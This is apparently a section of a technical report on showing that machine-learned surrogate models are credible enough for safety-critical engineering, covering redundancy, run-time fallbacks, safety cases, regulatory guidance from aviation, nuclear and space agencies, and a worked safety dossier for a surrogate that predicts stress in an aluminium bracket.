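A safety margin makes small prediction errors harmless. If a bracket can carry 1.5 times its predicted load, a 10% error in that prediction will not break it. Engineers can often show by testing that errors above 10% are uncommon, but not that errors never occur. This margin does not protect against a rare prediction that is wrong by a factor of two.

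An independent check can catch some of these larger errors. Suppose a surrogate makes a dangerous error in one design in 1,000, and a separate check misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through in one design in a million. Engineers can demonstrate each rate with about 3,000 failure-free cases.

Redundancy works best when the check fails independently of the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate makes a dangerous error in about one design in 1,000, and 5% of those errors come from a flaw in its simulator. A check that relies on the same simulator misses all of that 5%, so a dangerous error gets through in about one design in 20,000. A second network trained on the same simulations is therefore a much weaker check than a physical measurement. Butler and Finelli also argued that testing cannot establish independence at very low failure rates,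 so redundancy does not entirely avoid the difficulty of demonstrating those rates.

#### Run-time limits and fallbacks

Engineers can also limit the conditions in which a model may act and provide something else to take over. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024), in *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, describe a system that recommends actions to the operators of an advanced nuclear reactor. Its neural networks estimate conditions that sensors cannot measure and forecast how the reactor will respond to a recommended action. The system has two safeguards:

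- A data-coverage check measures the uncertainty of a network's estimate. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the check treats the reactor's state as outside the training data.
- After the operators act, a discrepancy checker compares the forecast with the reactor's actual state at set times. If the difference exceeds a limit, it signals that the reactor should shut down.

If the reactor's state is outside the training data when the discrepancy checker runs, the checker treats the limit as exceeded and calls for a shutdown. This default is cautious, but it depends on the networks' uncertainty estimates, which can fail to flag unfamiliar conditions. One of the quantities the checker compares is also a fuel temperature estimated by a network, so the checker could miss an error shared by the forecast and the estimate.

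The right fallback depends on the system. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft needs a simpler system that can keep it flying. For a surrogate used in design, the fallback is usually the simulator or a physical test. False alarms could trigger the fallback, shutting down a healthy reactor or sending most designs back to the slow simulator.

#### A structured safety argument

A safety case is a written argument that breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence that a reviewer can inspect. Reviewers can find gaps more easily in a safety case than in a long report of test results.

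Models that predict critical heat flux help set the safety limits of nuclear reactors. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues drew on 40 years of reviews by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write a general safety case for such models. Its main claim is that the experimental data are sound, the developers built the model sensibly, and they have measured its error properly.

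The third part is the most relevant to the problems of held-out error. Its goals include

- defining the application domain and preventing use outside it,
- checking how densely the validation data cover the conditions in which engineers expect to use the model,
- justifying predictions where data are sparse, and
- finding regions where the model tends to err in the dangerous direction.

Another goal is to use the same computer code, because a different code could calculate different flow conditions for the same reactor.

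Most of these goals make as much sense for a neural network as for an older formula. Developers of a network would probably struggle most to justify the model's mathematical form. An argument can look complete and still overlook a way for the model to fail, so reviewers need to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

### Rules for models used in design

When engineers use a model in design, they have time to check its output before anyone builds or operates the product. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) bases its approach to tools on this. Under this approach, a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The bracket surrogate might therefore need no formal qualification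 for screening, but would need it to replace the strength test.

NASA is explicit about learned surrogates. If they support critical decisions, they face the same credibility and risk evaluations as other models. As applicable, NASA wants evidence that

- there are enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence that the application needs,
- the data include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones,
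- developers have looked for coincidental patterns in the data, and
- the data are not so clean that the model cannot handle noisy inputs.

Developers of a large neural network can hardly meet the first of these literally, so showing that retrained networks agree in the conditions of use is probably more useful. NASA also warns that buyers of a commercial model may be unable to examine its training data, which can make evaluation difficult or impossible. The standard is mandatory only when a NASA programme or office adopts it, and projects can adapt its requirements with approval.

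The NRC has no separate rules for learned models. In October 2024, it published an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which found that the existing framework was generally sufficient but needed clarification in some areas. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that the assessment found potential gaps in 71 guides. One of the eight gap categories is "special computations", which Nuclear Engineering International describes as calculations that AI could support, particularly where suitable databases exist. Critical heat flux, which has a large public database, seems to fit that description.

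The assessment recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing and documentation of computations. A working group at the NRC preferred to issue guidance suited to each use. New regulations and reliance on industry standards for AI were among its least preferred options. Dennis notes that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether the evidence is complete, and that early meetings between them have helped.

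ASME's portfolio of March 2026 includes no standard from its machine learning subcommittee, VVUQ 70. ASME's web page *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists the subcommittee but no published or upcoming standard from it. According to *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, the subcommittee has recently focused on a framework for judging whether a learned model is credible.

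Kaizer, who chairs the subcommittee, proposes limiting the framework to models that predict physical values. He starts from axioms, basic statements that must be true of any credible model, and reviewers would check whether developers can reasonably demonstrate each one. Most existing frameworks rely on past experience, so they may miss new kinds of error. The axioms are meant to cover such errors too, but they can do so only if the list is complete.

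### Rules for models running on board

When a learned model runs on an aircraft in flight, nobody has time to check its output with a simulator or laboratory test. It may also run for millions of hours across a fleet. Regulators therefore want evidence about the whole system around the model, including the crew.

EASA wants evidence that an AI system works safely within a declared operational domain, whether the system processes information without any link to decisions (level 0), assists people (level 1), acts under human oversight (level 2) or may act with little or no human intervention (level 3). The evidence covers the training data, robustness tests and control of the installed software version. Authorities should also ask how the operator will detect changes in the data or a decline in performance once the system is in service. If the plan relies on a pilot to take over, they should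 ask whether a pilot could realistically do so in an emergency.

These requirements are not yet settled. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a new draft of its technical guidance. The draft extends the guidance to level 3 and to more kinds of AI, such as reinforcement learning.

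The joint standard on machine learning (ED-324/ARP6983) is not finished either. The American organisation SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a committee in 2019 to write it. It covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems and equipment that contain machine learning, which suggests that it will not apply to a surrogate that engineers use only in the design office. In August 2025, the two organisations were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

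### Is causal knowledge necessary?

Researchers in medicine have gone further than most engineering bodies in discussing the knowledge a learned model requires. *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of machine learning predictors* (Aldieri, Gamage and colleagues, 2025) presents 12 statements that 35 experts supported, including that predicting a quantity requires some causal knowledge of the system.

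In a physics-based model, this knowledge is explicit, in the form of a law that has survived many attempts to disprove it. In a learned model, it is at best implicit in the training data, which directly show only correlations. Developers can gain confidence that a correlation is causal only by repeatedly trying to disprove it with new test sets. The statement therefore does not require developers to explain the mechanism, but a single good test score would not be enough.

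The experts require the error to be below the acceptable limit at every tested point, whereas held-out error is an average. They also require the measurement uncertainty to be at most a tenth of that limit. In the earlier validation example, the acceptable error was 10 and the measurement uncertainty was 3, so the experiment would not qualify.

Some researchers consider missing inputs the most critical difference between learned and physics-based models. Developers may leave out a quantity because it hardly varied in the training data and so seemed irrelevant, such as gravity when pendulums are timed only on Earth. The laws behind a physics-based model should show that such a quantity matters.

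Aldieri and colleagues suggest two protections. The first is to approve the model for a narrow use and widen it as developers test it on more varied cases. The second is a "safety layer" that records many more quantities than the model needs and compares each new case with the training and test cases. If a new case differs too much, the system refuses to predict or gives a warning. For example, a model of concrete might use only the mass of fly ash, but a record of which power station supplied the ash would reveal a change of material. But this requires collecting all these quantities for every training and test case, and the layer still cannot detect a change in something nobody recorded.

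This approach seems useful for engineering, where developers often know which quantities might matter even if they cannot predict how. Causal knowledge matters most when engineers plan to change the design or the conditions.

### A dossier for a hypothetical surrogate

Kirsch and colleagues note that there is still no standard way to present evidence that a surrogate is credible. The example below shows what a simple dossier could contain.

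Suppose a company makes aluminium brackets that hold pumps in launch-pad equipment. It has tested many sizes to destruction, but for new sizes it wants to replace these tests with a surrogate trained on 4,000 simulations. The surrogate predicts peak stress from a bracket's dimensions and load. A broken bracket could cause a severe injury, which is level IV on NASA's scale. The company has ample test data on similar brackets but none on the new sizes, so the surrogate's influence is level 4, and the grid requires the full standard.

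The company also decides to measure the strain in the first bracket of each new size under its working load. The measurements would provide some data on the real part and would arguably lower the surrogate's influence to level 3, where managers have discretion.

| Claim | Evidence | What would void it | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers use the surrogate only for this shape and alloy, with steady loads at normal temperatures | A context of use and error limits, both approved before testing | A new shape, alloy or manufacturing process, or a vibrating load | No change unless the use widens |
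| The training data cover this use | Traceable simulations that include overloads and unusual load angles, mesh-refinement checks and a record of sparse regions | A bug in the simulator or a new simulator version | Repeat the coverage check |
| For designs that the search selects, the simulated stress is at most 4% above the surrogate's prediction | 300 audit rounds without a failure | A larger error, or a new search method | Run 300 new rounds |
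| The real stress is at most 8% above the simulated stress | Measurements on 20 brackets from several batches, with predictions recorded beforehand | A new supplier, or a measurement above the limit | Still valid if the simulator is unchanged |
| The program refuses unfamiliar designs and sends them for a full test | Trials with inputs outside the training range, in sparse regions and from an unknown supplier | An engineer bypassing the check | Recalculate the limits and repeat the trials |
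| The strain measurement catches badly wrong predictions | Trials with deliberately wrong predictions | A skipped measurement, or a gauge too far from the peak stress | Compare past measurements with the new predictions |

The two error limits determine the safety margin. If both hold, then

real stress ≤ 1.04 × 1.08 × predicted stress ≈ 1.12 × predicted stress.

Suppose the alloy starts to deform permanently at 400 MPa. A bracket with a predicted stress of 356 MPa could just reach that stress. The company therefore accepts a bracket only if the prediction is at most 320 MPa, so the real stress should not exceed 359 MPa. Brackets with higher predictions go to the simulator and then to a destructive test.

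The evidence for the 4% limit is stronger than the evidence for the 8% limit. After 300 audit rounds without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the surrogate's choices break the 4% limit. With only 20 measured brackets, it can have the same confidence only that fewer than about 14% of brackets break the 8% limit. The lower acceptance level compensates for some of this uncertainty. Even if the surrogate was wrong by its full 4%, an accepted bracket would deform permanently only if the real stress were at least 20% above the simulated stress. The strain measurement gives further protection against an error that large.

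Dividing the argument into separate claims also shows what the company has to repeat after a change. If it retrains the surrogate on more runs of the same simulator, the bracket measurements still support the simulator, but the audit results no longer apply. If it switches to a new supplier, the surrogate still matches the simulator, but the company needs measurements on the new supplier's brackets.

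Auditing a model retrained every month would require 3,600 simulator runs a year, almost as many as the original training set. It would usually be better to keep one version fixed, collect new data and retrain only when the expected improvement is worth a new audit. ASME's model life cycle guide, VVUQ 50.1, covers maintenance as part of using a model and includes a final stage for retiring it.

Before the company switches to a retrained version, it should run that version on every bracket it has already approved. If a prediction now exceeds 320 MPa, engineers need to investigate that bracket, even if the new version has a lower average error.
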